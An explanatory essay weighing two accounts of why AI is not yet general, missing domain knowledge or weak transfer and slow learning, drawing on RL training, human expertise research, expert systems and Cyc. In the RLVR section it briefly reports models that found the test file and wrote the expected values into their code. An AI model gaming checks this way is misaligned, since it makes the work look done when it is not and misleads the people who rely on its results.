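# What keeps AI from being general: missing domain knowledge, or weak transfer and slow learning?

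## Two accounts of what AI still lacks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do the full range of mental work that people do, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. Current AI is powerful but uneven. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write working software and solve contest mathematics. They have also taken in nearly every book on driving but cannot drive a car, as the news site Transformer points out in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

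There are two competing explanations for this unevenness. The knowledge account holds that a system fails in a field because nobody has yet gathered that field's expert knowledge and practice material and trained the system on it, which takes time and money. The learning account holds that the systems carry over too little from one field to the next and need too much material in each, so gathering more will add skills without ever making them general. Which account is right matters a good deal for forecasting. AGI's arrival can be roughly scheduled if the knowledge account is right, but under the learning account it depends on a research discovery that nobody can schedule.

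### The vocabulary

A domain is a group of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as tax law, Python programming, cooking or plumbing. The borders between domains are loose, which makes domains hard to count. For example, German and French tax law could count as one domain or two.

Transfer is improvement on one task or domain that results from training on another. Knowing Spanish, for example, makes Italian easier to learn. In negative transfer, earlier training makes performance on another task worse, as when a British driver newly arrived in France looks right at a junction while the cars come from the left. This happens in neural networks because a network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people start using the system. If two tasks need different values for the same weights, training on one can worsen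 performance on the other.

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The Transformer article's writer passed the driving test in Florida after fifty hours of supervised driving, which is a fair everyday standard of good sample efficiency.

Language models acquire their skills in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model predicts the next word or word fragment (a "token") across trillions of tokens of text. After every prediction, it gets a small correction based on the token that actually came next.

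In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which comes later, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic (the company that develops Claude), explained the method to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025). His typical checks were the right answer to a mathematics problem and the unit test, a small program that checks whether a piece of code works. The model has to succeed sometimes, or training has nothing to reinforce. The check also has to be hard to cheat. Douglas mentioned models that found the file containing the test and wrote the expected values straight into their code.

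Such practice happens in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace, program or game with tasks and a scorer. A flight simulator is a familiar example for people. An environment for a model might include a mock travel site, an instruction to book the cheapest Tuesday flight to Lisbon, and a script that checks the booking.

In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The model picks up a task from the material in the current session. For example, given two sample letters, it can write a third in the same style. It doesn't carry what it learned into the next session.

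### Learning in training and learning in a session

People who argue about sample efficiency often mean different things by it. Some mean efficiency during training, which is how much text or how many scored attempts a model needs before its weights hold a skill permanently. Others mean efficiency within a session, which is how many examples a finished model needs in its prompt before it does a new task properly. A language model can be very bad at the first and quite decent at the second. It trains on far more words than any person could read in a lifetime, yet given three product descriptions in a house style, it will usually write a fourth successfully. A critic who cites the amount of training text and an enthusiast who cites the product descriptions can therefore both be right without refuting each other.

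But Patel complained to Douglas that a model can become rather good midway through a session, once it has built up context, and then lose all of this when the session ends. Douglas replied that developers had so far tried only one remedy, which is to have the system write notes on what the user wanted and include them in the next prompt. He left open whether notes will be enough or whether the weights have to change for each user.

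Comparing a teenager's fifty hours of driving practice with the millions of miles behind a self-driving car is also misleading, because it leaves out the years the teenager has spent seeing, moving and judging distances. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains the objection that people do not learn driving from nothing in thirty hours; they "fine-tune" on it, meaning they train briefly on top of everything they learned earlier. The fair comparison is therefore between the teenager's hours and the training an already trained network needs to learn one more skill. Patel considers this comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) and thinks the machines still do worse. He argues that an educated person can pick up another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas a pretrained model still needs the equivalent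 of a hundred.

### The knowledge account

Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken defended this account most plainly in that 2025 interview. Douglas began from the claim that reinforcement learning had finally worked on language models. Given the right feedback loop, it produced expert performance, though he thought only competitive programming and mathematics had shown this conclusively. Nothing in the algorithm limits it to those two fields. He argued that software came first because code is easy to check, by compiling it and running tests, and because the internet already holds enormous amounts of it. Robotics lags behind programming, he said, mainly because there is no comparable public archive of human movement.

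Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely and developers had to teach the model every task individually, one should expect white-collar jobs to be automated within five years, because collecting the data costs little compared with the value of the work. Douglas agreed that current algorithms would suffice, given enough of the right kinds of data. The argument is strong because a company can train a model in a skill once and sell that skill in every copy, so it can afford a training process that would be absurd for a person. Patel, who takes the other side of the debate, makes the same point. A human who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would reach retirement age before finishing, but an AI developer can pay for that training and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

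Douglas also conceded that there was no evidence that models learn as sample-efficiently as humans do, a point people tend to leave out when they cite him. On the knowledge account this is tolerable, because a model with poor sample efficiency needs more data but can still learn what it lacks.

Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) divides data shortages into three kinds, a division he credits to Herbie Bradley. Developers may lack quantity (more of the data they already have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (data on skills that are absent altogether). His example of poor coverage is building a financial model in Excel. The internet contains plenty of finished spreadsheets but few step-by-step records of somebody building one. The knowledge account is mostly about poor coverage and, to a lesser extent,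 poor quality.

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that the tacit knowledge and experience of specialists "are now the bottleneck to further AI progress". For example, training a model to replace an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's servers running, would take environments that reward reliability, security and catching bottlenecks early. Simple test cases reward none of these. They also point out that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3, yet AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and code. They attribute this difference mainly to the training data. Their company makes what they say is in short supply, which is a reason to discount their argument somewhat, but the AlphaGo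 Zero comparison holds regardless of that interest.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize accept that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks generalises poorly and breaks down outside the situations seen in training. They propose training models on thousands of varied environments, which they say will lead the models to adapt quickly to tasks they weren't trained on, just as GPT-3 did after pretraining on varied text. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes a problem. The three estimate that raising reinforcement learning to the computing budget of a frontier pretraining run would take roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks, though they trust this figure only to the order of magnitude. To get enough tasks, they suggest having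 models rebuild existing software from a specification and checking the results against the original program.

Mechanize is betting that enough collecting will eventually produce transfer, whereas Bricken's forecast could hold even if transfer never improved. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that rebuilding software would be the last step, since a superb coder may still be a poor manager or planner outside software. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* is sceptical of a related hope, that the environments so far have been bad and that good ones would bring a sudden jump in ability.

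Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who does not sell training environments, holds a version of the knowledge account. He thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra restates his idea: a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from those failures, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan's diagnosis resembles Douglas's, but his timetable is much longer.

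### The learning account

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped to establish that bigger networks work better, so his change of mind about whether scale is enough carries some weight. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example, reported by the technology site CTech, of a coding assistant that fixes one bug and introduces a second. When told about the second, it apologises and brings back the first, and this can repeat indefinitely. Sutskever blamed reinforcement learning for making models too narrowly focused, and companies for designing their training with benchmarks in mind. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it but gains little for anything else. According to *Highlights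 from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what the systems can do.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, reached the same conclusion earlier, through theory. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. By that definition, no list of skills, however long, shows how intelligent a system is.

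Patel (2025) makes the most developed case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies now buy training environments from a supply chain of firms that build them to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make this advance teaching a waste, or they won't, which would mean AGI is not close. People don't need a special training phase to rehearse every program they may one day have to use.

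Patel illustrates the central disagreement with a dinner conversation. A biologist explained that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a network for it would be easy. Patel agrees, but points out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist will be doing something else next month. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job.

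A reasonable reply is that teaching a common skill once, during training, may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it afresh for every customer. If so, the companies' purchases are weak evidence of how well their models could learn. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools. He thinks it fails for the rest, because most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company and one situation. By 2026 he had conceded somewhat more. In *The data black hole*, he agrees that developers can train models to do common office tasks, and that the AI companies' revenues show how much this is worth. He still has doubts about work that regularly involves problems unlike anything in the data, and he says the amount of such work depends on the job.

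Patel and Sutskever infer weak transfer rather than measure it, Patel from the behaviour of buyers and Sutskever from that of a coding assistant in 2025. Transformer, in a piece largely about researchers who share these doubts, acknowledges that scaling continues to work and that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop.

The two sides also use "generalise" in different senses. Forethought distinguishes trained networks from learning algorithms. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm behind it, in DeepMind's AlphaZero, mastered both games after practising each. Similarly, the transformer, the network design behind language models, was first used for text but also works on images and sound. Today's methods are therefore already general in the sense that they can learn nearly any field if given data from it. Douglas and Bricken rely on this sense. Sutskever and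 Patel are criticising the trained network and the amount of data the algorithm needs to produce it.

### Generality or adaptability

Richard Ngo had made much the same distinction in 2020, in *AGI Safety from First Principles*. In the task-based approach, developers train systems separately for each job, much as engineers had to design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from a broad range of tasks and then handles new ones with little or no specific training. Ngo expected the task-based approach to go far in fields with plentiful data but to struggle with jobs like running a company, where feedback takes years and examples are few. Douglas and Patel would both agree with most of this, but they differ over how much valuable work resembles running a company.

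Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose giving up generality as a goal. Their group includes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and a long-standing critic of language models. They sort existing definitions of AGI along two axes. One separates systems that can do tasks straight away from systems that can learn to do them. The other is scope, which ranges from any task at all to the important part of what humans do. A system built as Bricken describes would satisfy a "do" definition but could still fail a "learn" definition, so two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

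Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general either. They say people are good at what evolution needed and poor at much else, and overrate their abilities because they judge them by human standards. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player ever, yet an ordinary computer program beats him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this argument confuses universal intelligence with general intelligence. He says the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

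They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside human abilities. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They prefer this goal partly because testing whether a system can do everything would require an endless list of tests, whereas learning speed is a single quantity.

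The measure is good, but the accompanying argument for specialisation is weaker. It rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats all others on every problem. The theorem averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern in them, so it can't settle how much accounting has in common with tax law. That is an empirical question, as is the amount of negative transfer between any two tasks. The measure also needs a unit for speed, since a system may learn in little time but need millions of examples. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks count as useful. They take their measure from the learning account, but would accept a large collection of specialists, which is roughly what the knowledge account promises, provided that new specialists can be developed quickly.

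### What an added domain costs

Some arithmetic shows where the two sides part. It is an illustration, and its numbers correspond to no published estimate. Suppose there are K domains, that a system starting from scratch needs n examples to master any one of them, and that earlier training saves a fraction t of the examples in every domain after the first. The first domain costs n and each of the others costs n(1 − t), so the total is

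n[1 + (K − 1)(1 − t)].

If learning one domain from scratch takes n = 100,000 examples, learning a thousand with no transfer (t = 0) takes 100 million. If earlier training saves nine tenths of the examples for each later domain (t = 0.9), the total falls to about 10.1 million. With negative transfer (t < 0), it exceeds 100 million. A more hopeful assumption is that savings grow with experience, so that the second domain takes n/2 examples and the k-th takes n/k. The thousand domains then take about 750,000 examples in total, and the last takes 100.

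| Assumption | Total for 1,000 domains | Total for 1,000,000 domains |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer (t = 0) | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Constant saving (t = 0.9) | 10.1 million | 10 billion |
| Growing saving (n/k) | 750,000 | 1.4 million |

Someone who holds the knowledge account looks at the left-hand column and asks how fast the industry can collect examples. At 10 million a year, the worst case takes ten years, and a constant saving of nine tenths reduces that to one. A rich industry could finish projects of that size. Someone who holds the learning account looks at n and t, and then at the right-hand column, because K may grow without limit. If every laboratory's way of preparing slides is a small domain of its own, and new ones keep appearing, the industry can never finish collecting and has to keep pace with the new domains. At 10,000 examples per domain, an industry that collects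 10 million a year can cover a thousand new domains a year and falls behind on the rest. This problem nearly disappears in the bottom row, where the hundred-thousandth domain takes a single example, and such a system would be general by anybody's definition. In these terms, Mechanize forecasts that broader training will move the industry from the middle row to the bottom one.

The same arithmetic explains why the two complaints in the learning account are so hard to distinguish. Davidson, crediting Tom Cunningham, remarks that weak generalisation and weak sample efficiency are probably intertwined, because both show up as poor ability in domains where data is scarce. In the formula, an added domain requires n(1 − t) examples. A system that needs 100,000 examples from scratch but saves nine tenths of them through transfer will need 10,000 for the next domain, and so will a system that needs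 only 10,000 from scratch and saves none. With only 500 examples, their failures look the same from outside. Telling them apart would require training a fresh network on the new domain alone and comparing the results, which hardly anyone can afford to do with a frontier model.

Real domains differ in size and overlap unevenly, so t would be high between Spanish and Italian and near zero between Italian and plumbing. The time it takes to get an example also varies widely, from seconds for a unit test to years for a lawsuit's verdict.

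### Observations that would separate the accounts

The most direct evidence comes from domains a model was not trained on. For example, a model could be trained heavily on programming and mathematics, but not on contract law, and then tested to see whether its contract law had improved. A large gain would undercut Sutskever and Patel's premise that transfer is weak, while a small one would count against Mechanize's forecast but not Bricken's. It is hard to confirm that a domain is untrained, because companies seldom publish what they trained on.

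The data needed for each added domain is n(1 − t), and its trend over time matters more than its level. A steady fall as training broadens would mean that collecting more data is moving AI toward generality. If the hundredth office skill takes as many expert demonstrations as the tenth did, developers will have to keep collecting data for each skill separately. We can't tell which is happening from total spending. Patel reports that suppliers of expert data and environments earn billions of dollars a year, but spending could grow because developers are adding domains at a constant cost per domain or because they are teaching harder skills within the old ones.

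Both accounts predict that models will be weak in thinly documented fields, so testing models there helps decide between the accounts only if people are tested on the same material. If missing knowledge explains the weakness, people who have only the same thin record should struggle too. If people instead become competent from a few dozen cases and a model given those cases does not, the difference must come from how the model learns rather than from a shortage of data.

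Testing how systems learn in unfamiliar settings prevents developers from collecting the relevant knowledge in advance. Researchers can place a system in a game, a workplace or a piece of software that did not exist when it was trained, and compare how many attempts it needs to become competent with how many people need when they are also new to it. If systems match people without earlier practice on close relatives of the test, that would refute the learning account's central claim. If they match people only after their developers have built a few thousand environments much like the test, Patel could fairly say that this is what he has been describing.

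## Human experts and hand-built expert systems

Both accounts measure AI against people, so it helps to know how people become experts and how much of their expertise they can use in another field. Early AI researchers also had to form a view on this to decide what to put into their programs. Herbert Simon ran some of the best-known experiments on human expertise and also helped write one of the first AI programs.

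### What a chess master has learned

In the late 1930s and early 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players think. He found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but they consider better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position from memory almost perfectly after looking at the board for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then set it up from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and in others the pieces were on random squares. On real middle-game positions, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On the random boards the master's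 advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from having learned the patterns that chess games produce, not from an exceptional memory in general.

Chase and Simon proposed that people can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but that one item can be a familiar group of pieces, which they called a chunk. Someone whose chunks each hold four or five pieces can remember more than twenty pieces. The players couldn't report their chunks, because people recognize patterns too fast for them to notice how they do it. So Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a board that stayed in view, and noted which pieces they placed after each glance. Pauses of more than about two seconds seemed to mark the borders between chunks.

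The sample was only three players, but the results agreed with de Groot's. In a follow-up test, the master knew the games that four of the positions came from, yet he remembered those positions hardly better than the unfamiliar ones (83 percent of the pieces versus 79 percent). It is therefore unlikely that he was just recalling famous games.

Simon and his colleagues estimated that a chess master knows around 50,000 chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this far too high. He argued that a master needs fewer than half as many if the same pattern counts only once, whichever color the pieces are and wherever they stand on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this with mirror images. Flipping a board from left to right moves the patterns to unfamiliar squares but preserves nearly everything that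 matters in the game, including which piece attacks which. The 25 players in the experiment remembered the mirrored positions less well, which should not have happened if chunks ignored location. In a computer simulation that stored patterns together with their squares, average recall fell from 65 percent to 53 percent when the board was flipped from left to right. Gobet and Simon took these results as support for the original estimate. The results also suggest that a master's knowledge transfers imperfectly even to the other side of the same board.

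Simon and Chase thought that learning enough patterns to play chess at master level takes 10,000 to 50,000 hours, according to *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* (Chang and Lane, 2018). Later estimates put the minimum nearer 3,000 hours of deliberate practice. A master who took 10,000 hours would have learned an average of five new patterns an hour, which is not especially fast. Simon and Chase accepted that talent also plays a part.

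### How little carries over

Schools once taught Latin partly in the belief that it trained the mind for other subjects. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested this kind of belief on small, measurable tasks. Participants practised marking certain words on a printed page, such as verbs or words containing both *e* and *s*. They also marked other kinds of words before and after the practice.

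One subject, W, practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes. W's time for a set amount of work fell from 617 seconds to 431, and errors fell from 22 to 11. W became only about 4 percent faster at marking other parts of speech, and errors on those rose from 15 to 50. Other subjects and tasks showed larger gains, but some of these came from taking the test twice. Eight people who had no training between the two tests were 5 to 14 percent faster the second time.

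Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over between tasks that share particular elements. After subjects practised looking for words containing *e* and *s*, for example, their accuracy improved most on words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, which each include one of the practised letters. The two researchers admitted that their experiments were rough and warned against relying on any one person's record.

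Researchers distinguish near transfer, between similar tasks, from far transfer, between tasks that have little in common. In *Does Far Transfer Exist*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled studies of whether chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises improve children's thinking and schoolwork. (Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.) They found small to moderate benefits, but better-designed studies showed smaller ones. Chess players may be cleverer than average because clever people take up chess.

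*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) then combined ten sets of studies, with almost 22,000 participants in total. It added video games and exercise games to the earlier list and included adults. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the trained group's extra improvement, measured in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.12 would lift an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

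| Training and test | *g*, all studies | *g*, stricter analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, tested on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, tested on reasoning, language and other distant skills | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All the kinds of training, tested on distant skills | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The stricter analysis uses only studies whose control group also did something mentally demanding, since people may do better just because they believe they are training their brains. It also corrects for journals' tendency to favor positive results. With both precautions, the near-transfer effect remains but the far-transfer effect disappears.

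This conclusion has critics. *Near and far transfer* reanalyzed Sala and Gobet's later data on music, found a significant benefit, and accused them of leaving out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the control groups. The broader finding has held up better than most in psychology, partly because so many kinds of training produced the same result. *Cognitive Training*, a later review, again puts the overall effect of far transfer at zero. But the training studied was mostly short courses, and years of schooling do seem to raise general ability somewhat, as Sala and colleagues acknowledge.

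These results weaken a popular argument against AI. On this evidence, Sutskever's student, who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and gains little for anything else, is fairly typical. If language models can't become good lawyers by practising mathematics, they share that limit with people.

### General ability and the speed of learning

Yet some people seem to be good at nearly everything. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. The same pattern appears across different mental tests, such as vocabulary, number series and puzzles about rotated shapes. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number that typically accounts for somewhat under half of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests.

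Abilities rise and fall together, yet in the training studies improving one doesn't improve the rest. The usual explanation is that the correlation comes from something people bring to every task. Abler people acquire knowledge faster in whatever field they take up, which is how Sala and colleagues explain people who excel in several fields. A physicist who becomes a fine cellist probably learned both subjects quickly, and the physics needn't have helped with the cello.

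People may therefore carry little skill from one distant field to another and still learn each new field quickly. In the formula from the previous section, a further domain takes n(1 − t) examples, where n is the number needed from scratch and t is the share that earlier training saves. The chess and music studies suggest that t is close to zero between distant human skills. But n must be fairly small, because people change careers and learn to drive in a modest number of weekends. The learning account requires only that people can learn a new field from much less practice than a machine can, not that they transfer skills widely.

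The training studies generally tested how well people performed a second task, and seldom how fast they could learn it. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth accepted that practice might leave a person no better at a second task but able to improve at it faster. Studies since then leave that possibility more open than a *g* of zero might suggest.

The other complication is that adults, like the teenager learning to drive, never start from scratch. They may need few examples because they transfer so much from earlier life. Experiments on chess lessons can't detect this transfer, because the children who don't get the lessons also have earlier experience to draw on. The general factor of intelligence can't settle the question either, because it describes differences between people and doesn't explain why people in general learn so quickly.

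### From general methods to expert rules

In the late 1950s Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. Its main method, means–ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. For example, moving a piano to a concert hall across town requires a van. The van can take the piano only from the street, so getting the piano down the stairs becomes the new goal.

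The General Problem Solver's method didn't depend on any one subject, and the program could prove simple theorems in logic and solve puzzles. But somebody first had to describe each problem in the program's terms, including the possible actions and which differences from the goal each would reduce. On larger problems, the number of possible sequences of actions quickly grew too large to manage.

DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues began at Stanford in 1965, took nearly the opposite approach. It did only one job, working out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses as peaks. The job is difficult because even a simple hydrocarbon with twenty carbon atoms has 366,319 possible arrangements. DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break to rule out most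 candidates and then compared the rest with the recorded spectrum.

One such piece of knowledge concerns ketones, in which a carbon–oxygen group with a mass of 28 sits between two other parts of the molecule. The molecule tends to break on one side of the group or the other, and the group can stay attached to either part. A chemist therefore looks for two peaks whose masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, because both fragments include the group. General reasoning about goals and differences would not supply this trick, so somebody has to know it.

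MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, applied the same idea to medicine. It had several hundred rules for identifying bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. One of its best-known rules can be paraphrased like this:

- If the patient has a primary infection of the blood,
- and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body,
- and the bacteria probably entered through the digestive tract,
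- then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN worked backwards. To find out whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and then checked their conditions, either through further rules or by putting a question to the doctor. Suppose the first two conditions are certain and the doctor gives the third a confidence of 0.8. The program takes the weakest condition and multiplies it by the strength of the rule, so its confidence in *Bacteroides* is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a second rule independently supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, that rule closes four tenths of the remaining distance to certainty:

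0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736.

These confidence numbers weren't true probabilities, but they worked well enough. In a 1979 comparison by Victor Yu and colleagues, outside specialists judged about 65 percent of MYCIN's treatment choices for ten meningitis cases acceptable. None of the Stanford infectious-disease specialists in the comparison scored higher, but hospitals never used MYCIN routinely.

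MYCIN is also an early, clear example of the difference between a general method and general ability. Its developers removed the medical rules and kept the program that applied them, under the name EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". Other teams could then write new rules for it, and one built a system for interpreting lung tests. The whole reasoning program could be reused, but the knowledge of infections was almost no help in other fields, so each one needed its own rules.

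### The knowledge principle and its bottleneck

Feigenbaum concluded from this work that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows about its field, and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. He called this the knowledge principle. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) lists it first among what they considered the three major findings of AI to date. They wrote that to perform a complex task well, a program "must know a great deal about the world in which it operates". The knowledge account in today's debate descends from this principle, with training data in place of rules.

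The hard part of building an expert system was getting the knowledge from experts. A knowledge engineer would interview an expert, write rules, run the program on real cases and return with its mistakes. This was slow, and researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The chess experiments suggest one reason it was slow. If expertise consists largely of tens of thousands of patterns that people recognise but can't describe, an interview will miss most of it. Chase and Simon could find the patterns only by timing players' pauses. MYCIN's developers could get so far with a few hundred rules partly because doctors had already written down much of what they know.

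The finished programs were also brittle, meaning they could fail absurdly just outside their speciality. A program with rules only for infections can't detect that a patient's odd reading comes from a broken thermometer. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, traced both brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck to a lack of knowledge about the real world. They wrote that decades of work had convinced them that machine learning and language understanding, though attractive alternatives, couldn't scale up without a large store of this knowledge, which somebody would have to enter first.

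### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The name came from "encyclopedia", but Lenat wanted Cyc to contain the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Typical examples are that people who die stay dead and that a glass of water should be carried upright. Lenat's staff translated such facts into a formal language based on logic so that a program could combine them.

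The project was based on what *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* calls the breadth hypothesis. To behave intelligently in an unexpected situation, a system must fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. For example, someone who has never seen a particular computer virus may still cope with it by thinking about how diseases spread. Both require knowing a little about almost everything.

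Lenat and Feigenbaum also predicted thresholds at which more knowledge would change what a system could do. People would enter the first large body of knowledge by hand. Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn by reading ordinary text, with people helping where it got stuck. Eventually it would reach the edge of what people know and continue learning by running its own experiments. Unusually for AI, the prediction came with a plan that somebody carried out.

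By 1995, Cyc's staff had put 100 person-years into the project. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million axioms entered by hand. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical obituary of the project, puts the totals after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

The staff entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year in the first decade. The average over the whole forty years was about 15,000, at nearly seven dollars per axiom. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, so this is only a rough comparison, but it doesn't seem to show the predicted acceleration. A system that had crossed the threshold and begun to read for itself should have become many times more productive, and the forty-year average is only about 50% higher than the first decade's rate.

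Cyc did have some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a financial application that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart had placed two people next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc held the commonplace fact that people who sit next to each other know each other, so it could infer a connection that no document stated. An ordinary database search would have missed the connection, and so would an expert system with rules only about share trading.

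In the same article, a businessman named Stewart, who was helping to bring Cyc to market, explained that his people interviewed subject-matter experts and read company documents, then put this knowledge into Cyc. MYCIN's developers had done much the same, and this work was still necessary in 2016, after three decades of adding common sense to Cyc. Liu concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and adds that the company behind it was so secretive that outsiders had little chance to look for any. In *Logic, Math and AI*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram considers Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for something beyond logic, though he never managed to use it himself.

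### Smith's objection

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had objected to the plan long before its results were in. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), he argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum had started from the broad truth that intelligence needs knowledge and gone straight to the details of a huge database, without a theory of what knowledge is. He said they treated knowledge as a collection of explicit statements whose meaning stays the same wherever they appear. Smith thought that a statement's meaning depends on the situation and on what somebody is using it for. If a fridge has only a puddle of milk on its bottom shelf, "There's no milk" is true for someone who wants coffee but false for someone about to clean the fridge. He also thought that much of what people know, such as how a thing looks or how to handle it, doesn't take the form of statements.

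Lenat and Feigenbaum published a reply in the same journal issue. The best answer available to them was already in their original paper, whose third finding was that AI is an empirical science and that researchers must test their ideas on large problems. Nobody could know what a system with a million facts could do until someone built one. If context proved important, Cyc's staff could add facts about context, and they later divided Cyc into "microtheories", each a set of assertions that hold under shared assumptions.

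It was a fair reply in 1991, and the experiment was worth doing. But repairing each weakness with more entries meant that hardly any result could count against the plan, since its supporters could always say that the system had not reached the threshold yet. Smith's argument also fits the chess research better, because a master can recognise a position without being able to describe it, and an interviewer cannot write that knowledge down.

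### What failed in Cyc

Cyc is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand as a route to general intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against the view that AI isn't general because it lacks knowledge, since language models later acquired a great deal of the common sense Lenat wanted from text, without a hand-built foundation. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd were wrong that large-scale learning would have to wait for a store of knowledge. Their belief that breadth matters has held up much better, as GPT-3 showed.

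In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that AI researchers had spent seventy years repeatedly building their own understanding of problems into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off. General methods that could use increasing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually worked better. In 1997, a program that searched enormous numbers of chess positions beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton thought researchers should give programs ways to discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

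Cyc fits Sutton's pattern well, but his essay helps either side of the present argument less than its admirers think. He was writing about knowledge that people design into a system. A network that learns contract law from a million contracts also acquires human knowledge, but by a general method that improves with more data and computing power. People who think AI mainly lacks domain knowledge can accept all of this and reply that someone still has to supply the contracts, while those who blame weak transfer and slow learning can reply that Sutton favours better ways of learning over larger collections of data.

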